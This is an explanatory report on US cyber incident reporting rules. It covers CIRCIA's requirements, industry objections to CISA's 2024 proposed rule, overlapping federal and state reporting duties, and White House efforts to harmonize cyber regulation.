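# Industry objections to incident reporting burdens and the call to harmonize US cyber and AI reporting rules

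## How US cyber incident reporting works and where the duties overlap

A cyber incident report is a notice that an organization sends to a government body after someone breaks into its computer systems, disables them or steals data from them. It usually covers what happened and when, which systems and data the attackers reached, and how bad the damage was. In the United States, no single office collects these notices. A bank reports to bank regulators, a gas pipeline operator to the Transportation Security Administration, and a publicly traded company to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many companies must file several reports on the same attack. Trade groups object to this arrangement. They opposed the breadth of a federal reporting rule proposed in 2024, asked the White House to align the existing rules, and now argue that duties to report AI incidents (events in which an AI system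 causes or nearly causes harm) should not become another separate set of requirements. The strength of these objections depends on what the existing reports are for and how much they repeat each other.

US agencies want incident reports for different reasons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, wants early technical detail so it can link attacks that look separate and warn the next target. In November 2026 it released a revised form that describes intrusions in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wants investors to learn of serious damage to companies they own. Health and privacy regulators want to protect people whose records leaked. The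 Federal Communications Commission needs to know when phone networks go down, whatever the cause.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA. Others may report voluntarily, and CISA encourages them to. A 2022 law will change that once its implementing rule takes effect.

### What Congress fixed and what it left to CISA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires covered entities, meaning organizations that have to report under the rule, to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours. The clock starts when the organization "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred, and CISA may not set a shorter deadline. An organization that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack itself was too minor to need a report. It must then send updates when it learns something substantially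 new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over, and it must preserve the relevant data. A law firm, insurer or incident response company may file on the organization's behalf, but the organization remains legally responsible for reporting.

Congress was much less definite about who has to report and about what. It told CISA to weigh three factors in describing covered entities: how much disrupting the organization could harm the country, how likely attackers are to target it, and how far damage to it could disrupt critical infrastructure. It also set a minimum for reportable incidents, which must involve a substantial loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious impact on the safety of operational systems, a disruption of business, or unauthorized access through a compromised cloud provider or other supplier. A mere threat of disruption made to extort money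 does not count, and neither does a break-in that the system's owner requested as a test. CISA decides how far above that minimum to set the reporting threshold, and most of the dispute over its 2024 proposal is about the threshold it chose.

The contents of the report are fairly settled. Congress requires it to cover the affected systems, the estimated dates, the effect on operations, the vulnerabilities the attackers used, the defenses in place, the attackers' methods and the categories of data they accessed. A ransom report also includes the amount, the type of currency and the payment address.

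In exchange for reporting, companies get protections under the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. The report is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and state open-records laws. Filing it does not waive legal privilege, nobody can sue over the act of filing, and neither the report nor drafts made solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court. Regulators at any level of government may not take action against the company using information they got only through a CISA report. These protections cover the report but not the incident itself, so server logs and emails that the company would have created anyway remain open to discovery in a lawsuit.

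CIRCIA's reporting duties do not bind private companies yet. CISA published the proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), on April 4, 2024, which made the final rule due 18 months later, in October 2025. CISA missed that date and sent a final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still pending on November 10, as Mascellino reported. The draft final text is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). The statute already sets the reporting deadlines and protections, but the final list of who must report is still uncertain.

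### The 2023 count of federal requirements

Congress knew that CIRCIA was adding to many existing reporting duties, so the law also created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, an interagency body under the Department of Homeland Security, to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" federal reporting rules. In September 2023 the Council published a survey of those rules, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, which is the source of most of the numbers in this debate.

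The Council found 52 federal requirements, of which 45 were in force and seven were proposed, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023) in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*. Twenty-two agencies ran the requirements then in force, using 13 separate forms and 10 websites. Only three of these agencies accepted another agency's form. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, still relied on these figures in November 2026.

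No company faces anywhere near 52 duties, because most of them apply to only one industry. The Transportation Security Administration alone has eight, spread across airports, aircraft operators, railroads, pipelines and so on. The Council also defined duplication broadly. According to Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), a requirement counted as duplicative if the same organization had to report the same incident to more than one federal agency. Two reports with hardly a fact in common would meet that test. The three in 22 is a better measure of the problem because it shows that a company that does owe two reports almost always has to fill in two forms.

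The rules also differed in their details, with deadlines ranging from one hour to 60 days. Some deadlines ran from when the company discovered the incident, some from when it had reasonable grounds to believe it had occurred, and some only from when it decided the incident was reportable. One rule used the term "substantial loss", another "serious impact" and another "disruption", and agencies interpreted these terms differently. Some agencies ran web portals, while others accepted narrative reports by mail, email, fax or phone.

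The Council's first remedy was a model definition that every agency could adopt. Under it, an incident is reportable if it leads to, or could reasonably lead to, any of these:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network
- a disruption or significant harm to the organization's ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- disclosure of, or unauthorized access to, non-public personal information of a significant number of people
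- potential operational disruption to other critical infrastructure

The phrase "could reasonably lead to" covers incidents that a company is still investigating. This makes the model definition broader than CIRCIA's minimum, which requires the harm to have occurred, so a company that asks for one common definition may get one that covers more incidents. The Council also suggested that agencies consider excluding breaches of properly encrypted data, which would narrow the definition. It proposed a standard deadline of 72 hours after a company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred, with a shorter deadline where critical services or public safety are at stake and possibly a longer one for some data breaches.

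Its other main remedy was a common form on which every agency would ask for the same core facts in the same terms. Agencies with special needs would add a module, and agencies whose statutes limit what they may collect would use a shorter version.

The Council could only recommend these changes because CIRCIA gives it no regulatory power. Some agencies also could not adopt the model because Congress had set their definitions or deadlines by law. The Council therefore asked Congress to let agencies align their rules despite those statutes, authorize them to collect and share common data, and exempt reported incident information from the Freedom of Information Act whichever agency holds it. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a July 2024 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, still listed harmonization among the department's difficulties in carrying out CIRCIA.

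### One ransomware attack, several reports

A hypothetical publicly traded company runs hospitals in three states. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, its staff conclude that ransomware has locked the patient record system. At noon on Wednesday, the company pays the attackers. On Friday, its executives decide that the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would care about it. The following Tuesday, investigators find that the attackers also copied patient files.

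| Report to | Trigger | Deadline | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, on the incident | Reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | Spot campaigns, warn other targets | Not yet owed; final rule under review |
| CISA, on the ransom | Payment | 24 hours | Follow the attackers and the money | Not yet owed; final rule under review |
| SEC, on Form 8-K | The company decides the incident is material | Four business days | Inform investors | In force in April 2026; trade groups want it gone |
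| Department of Health and Human Services | Discovery of a breach of patient data | 60 days at most for large breaches | Protect patients' privacy | Still part of compliance planning in October 2026 |
| Authorities in each affected state | Exposure of residents' personal data | Varies by state | Help residents protect themselves | Still a live duty in November 2026 |

If the CIRCIA rule were in effect, the incident report would be due on Thursday at 8 a.m. and the ransom report at noon. CIRCIA allows a single filing for both when the payment is made within the first 72 hours, so the company could file one report by 8 a.m. It could hardly argue that it is exempt. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the 2024 draft lists hospitals among the categories covered regardless of size.

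The SEC filing would be due the Thursday after that. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. This duty is the least certain of the set to remain in place, because in April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind it or narrow it sharply (Gharia 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). A company relying on the rule in December would need to check whether the SEC has acted since.

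The health report comes under the breach notification rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The time limit starts running on the second Tuesday at the latest, when the company learns that patient files are gone. That duty is old and looks stable, since Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a vendor's guide for health companies, treats the CISA deadline as one to plan for alongside HIPAA's. State reports are additional, and Healey points out that the federal count leaves out breach reports to every state with affected citizens. Some states set a fixed number of days, while others require only notice without unreasonable delay. If the ransomware also reached a medical device, the company might have to report to the Food and Drug Administration.

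The company will enter some of the same facts several times, in forms that do not match. Every recipient asks who the company is, what happened and roughly when. CISA and the SEC both ask about the effect on operations. CISA, the health department and the states all ask what kinds of personal data the attackers reached.

Beyond that common core, the reports require different information. Simon and colleagues observe that security agencies generally ask for technical threat information and operational consequences, while privacy regulators ask what information was stolen and what risk it poses to the people concerned. The attackers' payment address, for example, is useful to CISA but not to a patient. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to merging the reports. The SEC filing is public because its purpose is to inform the market, while the CISA report is confidential and may describe an unfixed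 vulnerability in the hospital's defenses. Combining them would defeat the purpose of one or the other. Healey argues that harmonization will keep failing until governments work out which decisions each report is supposed to inform, and the hospital's case supports that argument.

Only the CISA report is due in the first 72 hours, when the hospital's technicians are busiest. Even if the executives had judged the attack material as early as Monday, the SEC filing would not have been due until Friday. A bank or a pipeline company could have more reports due in those first 72 hours, because its regulators set shorter deadlines.

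### Harmonization and reciprocity

People often confuse the two remedies that come up throughout this debate, harmonization and reciprocity. Harmonization means making different regulators' requirements the same or compatible. For the hospital company, CISA and the health department would use the same terms and the same opening page of facts, and each would add its own questions. The company would still file twice, but it would write the shared part only once. Reciprocity means that one regulator accepts a report made for another. The health department would accept the CISA report instead of requiring its own, so the company would file once.

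CIRCIA's substantially similar exception is a limited form of reciprocity. It excuses a company from reporting to CISA if the company must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time, and if that agency has an agreement with CISA and a working way to pass the reports on. The exception would probably not help the hospital, because its health report may arrive too late, after 60 days, and its SEC filing lacks the technical detail. A defense contractor that must already report incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours is a far better candidate.

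The exception also removes only the report to CISA, leaving every other federal agency's requirement and all state requirements in place. A federal regulator could choose to accept the CISA report instead of its own, and U.S. Code provisions on the use of reports anticipate this. But once a regulator expressly lets companies meet its reporting duty through CISA, the ban on using the report against the company no longer applies to that regulator. The hospital would file one fewer report, but it would give the health department a detailed technical account of its security failures that the department could use against it. The hospital's lawyers might well prefer to file both reports.

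## What trade groups said about the 2024 CIRCIA proposed rule

The proposed rule filled 133 pages of the Federal Register. One day after it came out, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked CISA for 30 more days to comment, until July 3, in *Request for Extension on Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act* (Eggers, 2024). Most of the major trade letters date from the week before July 3. The trade groups generally supported mandatory reporting, but they objected to how many organizations and incidents the draft covered, how much information it required, and how little it did about the reports companies already file.

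### What CISA proposed and what it would cost

Under the proposed rule, an organization was a covered entity if it belonged to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and exceeded the Small Business Administration's size limit for its line of business (1,250 employees for a farm machinery maker, for instance). An organization was also covered if it met a test specific to its sector, and these tests often included small organizations. Active participation in a sector could be enough to belong to it, even for an organization that owned no critical infrastructure.

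CISA defined a substantial cyber incident in terms close to the four effects Congress set as a minimum: a substantial loss of data or systems, a serious impact on safety, a disruption of business, or unauthorized access through a supplier. It therefore set the threshold about as low as the law allowed.

Companies would use a web form to report the physical location of affected systems, their assessment of how well their response was working, and the name of anyone they had asked for help, among many other things. They would then have to keep the relevant logs, memory captures, forensic images and messages with the attackers for two years.

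CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the government. Industry's cost averages about $4,430 per entity, or $400 a year over the 11 years that CISA analyzed. Even if the reports accounted for all of industry's cost, each would cost only about $6,650. These figures make it hard to argue that the rule would be ruinous for a typical covered entity.

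Costs would vary widely around the $4,430 average. CISA expected about two reports for every three entities over the whole period, so at least a third of entities would never file one. Their main expense would be working out what the rule requires, which CISA ranked as the largest cost to industry, followed by keeping records and then reporting. A company that suffered a serious incident would pay much more than the average. CISA's cost summary also omits the burden trade groups complained about most, which was the damage that continues while an engineer fills in a form instead of restoring a server.

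The number of reports is very uncertain. Crain (2024), writing for the National Association of Manufacturers, noted that CISA's estimate for 2026 to 2033 ranges from 83,760 to 463,850. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Banks, Telecom and Electric Sectors Call for Changes to CIRCIA* (2024), eight associations said that CISA had significantly underestimated the volume, but they gave no figure of their own. Doubling the reports would double the reading for CISA but not the costs for industry, because reporting is the smallest of industry's three main costs. Crain argued that a report CISA cannot act on wastes the victim's time and helps nobody, so the agency should collect only what it can process. The worry about whether CISA had enough staff was reasonable, since more than two years later *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described an agency that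 was still recruiting.

### Who would have to report

Nearly every group thought the rule covered too many organizations, but they disagreed about how to narrow it. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, objected to the size test in its *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644 (April 4, 2024)*. It argued that revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a company's failure would do, and that the government's sector plans are too old and imprecise to define which companies belong to a sector. The chemical plan, for example, lists cosmetics along with pesticides. Business Roundtable suggested dropping the size test and relying on narrower sector tests.

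Dropping the size test alone would achieve little because, according to Crain, the sector tests account for almost 90% of the 316,244 entities. The manufacturers therefore wanted to narrow the sector tests and exempt small businesses from them, which would still use size as a filter. Crain's best example was that the draft covers all machinery manufacturing, including makers of lawn tractors. Crain was wrong to complain about makers of kitchen cookware and barbers' scissors, because the industry code given for them begins with 332, and the draft covers 331, 333, 335 and 336.

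Hospitals wanted the rule to cover more health companies. CISA had not included specific tests for health insurers, laboratories and health software companies, partly because it thought the size test would cover enough of them. In *AHA Responds to CISA Proposed Rule on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2024), the American Hospital Association replied that the whole sector depends on such companies, as the ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare had just shown. The association also checked CISA's statement that the rule generally exempted smaller hospitals, and estimated that fewer than 60 hospitals would qualify. An exempt hospital would need fewer than 100 beds and receipts below about $47 million, could not be a critical access hospital (a category of small, mostly rural hospitals), and could not offer emergency services to 50,000 people or more.

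The US Chamber of Commerce asked CISA on July 2 to revise the definitions of covered entity and substantial cyber incident, according to *U.S. Chamber seeks changes to key definitions in CISA incident reporting rule* (Friedman, 2024). The Chamber explained its position more fully in a joint letter with 20 other associations that October, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act Implementation* (2024). They wanted CISA to exclude foreign subsidiaries, any part of a company that does not supply critical infrastructure, and organizations such as trade associations and standards bodies. Some trade associations feared that the rule would cover them directly. One of them, ARA (2024), warned that readers could take the definition to include associations that own no infrastructure. Crain added that companies might stop joining voluntary security partnerships if taking part made them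 subject to regulation.

CISA argued that it needed broad coverage because no federal agency could see attacks across all sectors, and because it could warn others about a campaign only if enough victims reported. For that purpose, the attacker's method matters more than the victim's importance, because a gang that breaks into a lawn tractor factory may use the same flaw against a turbine factory the next week. Business Roundtable disagreed, writing that mandatory reporting should not be "a threat intelligence service provided by the private sector." The statute supports CISA on this point, since one stated purpose of the reports, which Crain quotes, is to identify the tactics and techniques that adversaries use. It gives less support to covering trade associations, which would add few incidents and could lose CISA some goodwill.

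### Which incidents would count

The American Gas Association (2024) and three partner gas and oil associations praised CISA for limiting reports to events that "actually jeopardize" systems, which excludes threats and near misses. They still wanted a higher threshold, as did all the other groups, and each proposed a different one.

| Group | Proposed test for a reportable incident |
|---|---|
| Gas and oil groups | Level 3 ("high") on the federal severity scale: a likely, demonstrable impact on public safety, security, the economy or public confidence |
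| Business Roundtable | Much the same level, measured with CISA's own incident scoring system |
| Manufacturers | A "critical" loss or disruption affecting critical infrastructure systems |
| Banks, telecom and electricity | A direct effect on operational capabilities, as the owners and operators determine |
| Hospitals | Counts of patients harmed, procedures canceled, ambulances diverted and money lost |

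The trade groups' strongest objection was to the word "disruption". The draft requires a loss of data to be "substantial" and an impact on safety to be "serious", but it covers any disruption of business. The gas groups worried about having to report a website outage that did not affect a pipeline. Senator Gary Peters, who co-wrote CIRCIA and chaired the Senate committee at the time, agreed in a letter the committee published (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2024). He called the draft "overbroad" and said that Congress had meant significant disruptions, not temporary ones. The statute's own minimum also says only "disruption", so CISA's draft was closer to the text than Peters's reading was. But CISA was free to set a higher threshold and had invited comments on adding a qualifier, so it could easily concede the point.

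Peters also wrote that CISA expected 200,000 reports a year, but CISA estimated about 26,000 a year and roughly 200,000 over the entire period.

The draft set no minimum level of harm for reporting access gained through a supplier. Crain proposed removing this separate trigger, so that companies would report such access only when it critically affected infrastructure. That would leave out many of the intrusions CISA most wants to hear about. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) names the SolarWinds attack as one of the reasons for the law. The spies in that attack entered many organizations through a software update and quietly stole information without stopping anyone's operations, so a test based on disruption would have missed most of the victims. Letting owners decide what counts, as the banks and utilities proposed, has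 a similar weakness, because the first victims of a campaign rarely know they are part of one.

Under the draft, if a hospital shuts down part of its network to contain an attack, the shutdown can make the incident reportable, and a higher threshold would not solve this problem. The hospital association said the rule punishes good practice. That overstates the burden of sending a confidential report, but an administrator deciding whether to disconnect a system should not have to think about paperwork. The association also observed that the length of an outage is a poor measure of harm by itself, since losing one system for a minute can be a disaster while losing another for weeks is a nuisance. The counts it proposed would be clearer than "substantial", although each sector would need its own set.

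### The first 72 hours and the updates

The American Hospital Association called the 72-hour requirement unreasonable. Congress wrote that deadline into the law, so CISA could not have relaxed it, but CISA did have some control over how much a company must report by then. The American Gas Association and its partners proposed three items for the first report: the severity of the impact, the estimated start of the attack, and the indicators of compromise (traces such as malicious files or network addresses other defenders can search for). Everything else would follow in stages. Crain preferred returning to the ten key elements on a form that CISA had published in April 2022.

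The gas groups were right that a request for "a description" of security defenses could take days to answer. But Congress requires reports to cover defenses, and the proposed rule already accepted that a company may not know everything in the first 72 hours. The groups' short list also leaves out the vulnerability the attackers used, which the next target most needs to know to patch its systems in time. A four-item first report that included the vulnerability would have been a better proposal.

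Trade groups also objected that companies would have to report details of attacks on their suppliers that they could not know. In CISA's example, a hospital cannot operate because ransomware has hit the company that runs its medical records software. The hospital would have to report, but it cannot describe the other company's defenses or how the attackers got in. The gas groups wanted the customer to give only its contact details, the supplier's name, the date it learned of the attack and the effect on its own operations. Business Roundtable asked that suppliers not have to describe the effects on their customers. Together, these requests would sensibly limit each company's report to what it knows firsthand.

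The dispute over updates stems partly from a misreading of CISA's draft. Business Roundtable objected to sending a supplemental report within 24 hours of finding any "new or different information". It asked for at least 72 hours, and for only a "significant update" to trigger a report. But the draft says "substantial new or different information", which is already close to that request. The gas groups read the draft as requiring updates "promptly", meaning without delay. They had found the 24-hour figure in CISA's discussion of the substantially similar exception and asked the agency to confirm that it was not a general deadline. CISA needed to clarify the deadline, but the burden was smaller than Business Roundtable described.

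Business Roundtable agreed with CISA that the 72-hour reporting period should start when a company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred, but disagreed about whose belief should count. CISA expected technical experts to reach that belief, usually within hours, while Business Roundtable said that executives may be needed to judge the harm. The October letter asked CISA to presume good faith unless a company delays unreasonably, out of concern that companies would otherwise report minor incidents just to be safe.

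### Records and confidentiality

CISA's own figures support the objection to record keeping, which the agency estimated would cost more than reporting. The gas groups said members might have to store up to six terabytes of data a day, but did not show how they calculated this. The two-year retention period starts only when the incident is over, and an investigation can take months or years. The American Hospital Association asked for a one-year limit, a cap on volume, and free government storage for anything above the cap.

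CISA wants companies to keep the records so that investigators can later work out how an attack happened and who was behind it. That is a good reason to keep logs and forensic images, and a reason to reject the gas groups' proposal to keep summaries instead of originals, because a summary leaves out any clue its writer missed. The groups also proposed letting companies discard material that the finished investigation has shown to be irrelevant, which would save money at little risk.

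Several groups feared that CISA would become a target for hackers. In early 2024, hackers entered CISA's systems through a flaw in Ivanti software and reached a tool that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken data, but the gas groups were still worried. A central file of the defenses and weaknesses of thousands of companies would be much more valuable to hackers. This is a good reason to collect less detail about network design, as the hospitals argued.

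The groups welcomed the exemption from freedom of information laws but wanted more legal protection. CISA held that a forensic report written to investigate an attack stays open to discovery in a lawsuit, even if the company also uses it to fill in the CISA form. Crain warned that companies would respond by writing less down or by sending everything through lawyers. That may happen, but protecting these reports would let a company shield ordinary evidence from the people it harmed by copying it into a federal report.

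Business Roundtable also objected that a company's answers to a CISA subpoena would lose their protection even if the company had honestly believed the incident was not reportable. The hospitals opposed all the penalties, which range from a subpoena to a lawsuit by the Attorney General and exclusion from federal contracts, because they fall on victims of crime. But the penalties apply only to victims who fail to report, and CISA would have few other ways to enforce the duty. Business Roundtable's objection is more persuasive, at least while the definition of a substantial incident remains vague.

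### Filing the same incident twice

All the groups complained of duplication, and the draft offered them less on this than on any other complaint. CISA said that CIRCIA does not override any other agency's authority, so companies would still have to file their existing reports, even where the requirements differ. It promised to work with other agencies to limit unnecessary overlap and asked for suggestions. The hospitals replied that CISA should agree on a single reporting process with other agencies before adding another requirement.

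The substantially similar exception cannot excuse anyone until CISA signs agreements with other agencies. Crain doubted that CISA could conclude many of them in a reasonable time and asked for temporary exemptions. The gas groups wanted agreements with every sector's lead agency in place, and publicly listed, before the rule took effect. Peters wanted them in place before the final rule, and objected that the draft left victims to check whether a valid agreement existed. Poireault reports that 72,000 of the covered entities are defense contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. A single agreement with the Pentagon could spare almost a quarter of all covered entities a second report, at least for incidents that their contracts already require them to disclose.

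Business Roundtable asked CISA to accept other agencies' reports without any agreement. CISA cannot do that, because the statute requires an agreement for the exception to apply. Business Roundtable made a stronger argument that CISA had read "substantially similar" as "equivalent", and that every extra question on CISA's form makes another agency's report less likely to match. A shorter form would therefore reduce both the work on each report and the number of reports.

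Some of the requests conflict. Business Roundtable wanted agencies to adopt the Cyber Incident Reporting Council's model definition wherever practical, although that definition is even broader than the one in the draft rule it opposed. The hospitals wanted a single report for all agencies and a guarantee that federal agencies would not share its contents. The Chamber's simpler proposal, described in Inside Cybersecurity's *U.S. Chamber urges Coast Guard to align maritime cyber rule* (2024), was to let one report to either CISA or the Coast Guard satisfy both. Business Roundtable also offered a workable solution to the sharing problem. A company would mark on the form whether its CISA report should count for other regulators, and they could use the report only if the company had said it should.

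### From the comments to White House review

The 21 associations that wrote in October 2024 asked CISA to keep talking with industry after the comment period closed. They also warned that a court would now decide for itself what "covered entity" means, because the Supreme Court had ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that June in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. This argument has some force against the broadest parts of the draft, such as its treatment of organizations that own no infrastructure, but less against the incident threshold, where CISA closely followed the statute's wording.

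CISA reopened the discussion only after missing the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. On February 13, 2026, it announced a series of town hall meetings on refining the rule's scope and burden. Energy and water companies complained again during the renewed debate about having to file several reports on one incident, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Business Roundtable sent a second letter on June 15 that repeats most of the first, including the misquoted trigger for updates. In it, the group gives more attention to the sector tests, which it now says could also cover too many companies, and asks CISA not to make the use of open-source software a reason for reporting.

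The final rule missed its target dates of May and September 2026, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay. On September 29, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. CISA sent the rule to the White House two days later. Companies can still ask to meet the reviewers, and Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* advised them to hurry because many such reviews take only a few weeks. This one had lasted almost six weeks when Mascellino's November report appeared. Until the government publishes the text, companies cannot tell whether CISA added a qualifier to "disruption", shortened the form or signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

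## The White House effort to harmonize cyber regulations

Incident reports are only part of the burden companies complain about. Regulators also tell them which defenses to maintain, ask for security plans and send auditors. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) began a White House effort to align this larger body of rules. The national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 had assigned this work to the office (ONCD), which coordinates federal cyber policy. The request asked companies where cyber rules conflict or repeat each other, and told them to leave incident reporting out of their answers.

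### What ONCD asked in 2023

ONCD wanted a common baseline of security requirements for every sector, which each sector's regulator could exceed. It also wanted reciprocity, meaning that one regulator would accept another's finding that a company complies. For example, if one regulator had found that a company properly uses multifactor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code), another would rely on that finding instead of checking again. This would spare the company a second audit, but it would not reduce the number of incident reports the company has to file.

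ONCD's request defined redundant rules narrowly. Two rules had to cover the same systems at the same company, and the agencies had to be able to drop one and still achieve the dropped rule's purpose. The hypothetical hospital company's SEC filing met the Cyber Incident Reporting Council's looser test for duplication, but it would not be redundant under ONCD's test because a confidential report to CISA would not inform investors.

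ONCD asked how much conflicting and redundant rules cost each year, in money or staff, and how each estimate was made. It excluded incident reporting rules because the Council was already studying them.

### What the 86 responses can show

The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses from 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as well as from trade associations, nonprofits and research organizations. ONCD drew three findings from them:

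- The lack of harmonization and reciprocity raises costs and also harms security, because compliance takes money from security programs.
- Businesses of every sector and size have the problem, and state and foreign rules add to it.
- The federal government is in a position to act.

The respondents represent more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations, but only because many of them are membership groups. One association answered for the whole chemical sector, and two answered for critical manufacturing. Organizations that were not bothered by overlapping rules had little reason to respond. ONCD noted that the summaries did not represent its own views. Harry Coker, then the National Cyber Director, was less cautious and wrote that the responses "have confirmed the scope of the challenge." The responses show that the complaint is common, but they do not measure the cost of overlapping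 rules.

The only figure for the burden in ONCD's key findings comes from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, which said that many security chiefs in its sector report spending 30 to more than 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance. The key findings give no method for this industry estimate. It covers all compliance, including work that fully harmonized rules would still require, so it does not show how much time harmonization would save. Finance is also an extreme case, with 15 of the 48 federal regulations that require incident reports, more than any other sector, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026).

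The responses are even weaker evidence about incident reporting. Some respondents raised it despite the instruction not to, and several suggested a single federal framework for incident reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Pushes White House, Congress for Single Cyber Standard* (2024). The issue clearly mattered to these respondents, but those who followed the instruction did not discuss it. The responses therefore cannot show how widespread the view was, how many hours a report takes or which reports require the same facts.

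### What the Chamber wanted, and what other respondents wanted

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted Congress to pass a national cyber law that set a high-level standard based on international technical standards, overrode substantially similar state rules and gave companies a defense against lawsuits. Under its proposal, a new White House office would drive harmonization, and agencies would have to justify in writing any rule that departed from the technical standards. The defense against lawsuits has little to do with harmonization, since it would not make rules more alike. The Chamber also conceded that international bodies can take a long time to agree on standards, which helps explain why regulators write their own.

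The Chamber was right that a harmonization plan should cover independent regulators, commissions such as the SEC that Congress set up to work at some distance from the White House. Without them, the plan would miss some of the rules companies find hardest to reconcile. The Chamber suggested starting with a narrow law that let someone chosen by the president convene these agencies to compare their practices. It also wanted every regulator to submit proposed cyber rules for review.

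Many respondents did not want a single standard. *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* (Chang, Fatima and Wong, 2024) analyzed the same 86 responses for the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank. It found that most respondents preferred rules tailored to their sector and developed with industry. The researchers sorted the respondents into five groups and used software to count words, find recurring topics and score the tone of the text. They measured 71 percent negative sentiment toward harmonization among 21 critical infrastructure organizations.

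The 71 percent figure deserves little weight. Companies that ask for harmonization use many negative words to complain about burdensome, conflicting rules, and software that scores tone can easily mistake the complaint for opposition. The preference for sector rules is a more serious problem. ONCD's plan allowed them, and Chang and colleagues thought that ONCD might have explained its aim poorly or that respondents might have misunderstood it. But each addition for one sector creates a new difference between regulators, so a small baseline with many additions would do little to reduce the differences companies already face. Respondents also thought that having fewer agencies handle reports and audits would reduce the burden, a change companies could support without agreeing on a common standard.

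### Why ONCD wanted a law

The day after ONCD released its summary, Nick Leiserson, who led the office's harmonization work, explained to a Senate committee why ONCD could not finish harmonizing the regulations alone (*Testimony of Nick Leiserson*, 2024). He argued that cybersecurity suits common rules better than most subjects. A bank and a water treatment plant need different environmental rules because their risks differ, but both run ordinary business computers and need to keep intruders out, so the same access rules should work for both.

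ONCD could coordinate and advise, but it wanted Congress to bring the independent commissions into the policymaking. Leiserson quoted the Chamber's letter on this point and backed a bill by Senator Peters, the committee's chairman, that would have included those commissions in developing a framework for all sectors. The bill would also have let ONCD run limited trials, with the regulated company's consent, to test whether a change cut administrative costs without weakening security. The trials were a particularly good idea because they could have produced measurements of savings, which the 2023 request did not.

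The Chamber's Eggers (2024) praised the testimony, writing in *Senate hearing tees up an important discussion on cybersecurity regulatory harmonization* that Leiserson had done ONCD "proud." According to the R Street Institute's *Congress needs to step in on cybersecurity harmonization, White House official says*, Chang thought ONCD's message had become more coherent but the office still had to win over the regulators.

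Congress did not pass Peters's bill before its session ended in January 2025. In July 2026, GAO reported on harmonization to Peters and a House committee chairman. It attributed ONCD's role to the statute that created the office and mentioned no newer law, so ONCD still seems to lack the powers Leiserson requested.

### What became of the pilot

ONCD had also begun building a pilot to test reciprocity in one subsector of critical infrastructure. ONCD wanted to learn how regulators could accept each other's findings when they design rules from scratch. Leiserson expected to complete the pilot in early 2025.

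ONCD does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, and GAO did not mention it in its July 2026 account of federal harmonization work. The regulators' forum that ONCD had been working through had not been active since late 2024. After an executive order in March 2025, the government paused work under a 2024 security memorandum, including harmonization, while it reviewed the memorandum. That review was still going on in June 2026. GAO sent ONCD questions in September 2025 and June 2026 but had received no answers by the end of June 2026. This does not prove that ONCD abandoned the pilot, but ONCD would have had good reason to tell GAO about a successful one.

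GAO concluded that many federal efforts had made limited progress. As of May 2026, the Department of Homeland Security had not reported what it had done about the eight recommendations in the 2023 survey. In March 2026, the administration promised in a new national cyber strategy to streamline regulation, but by July it had released no plan for carrying out the strategy.

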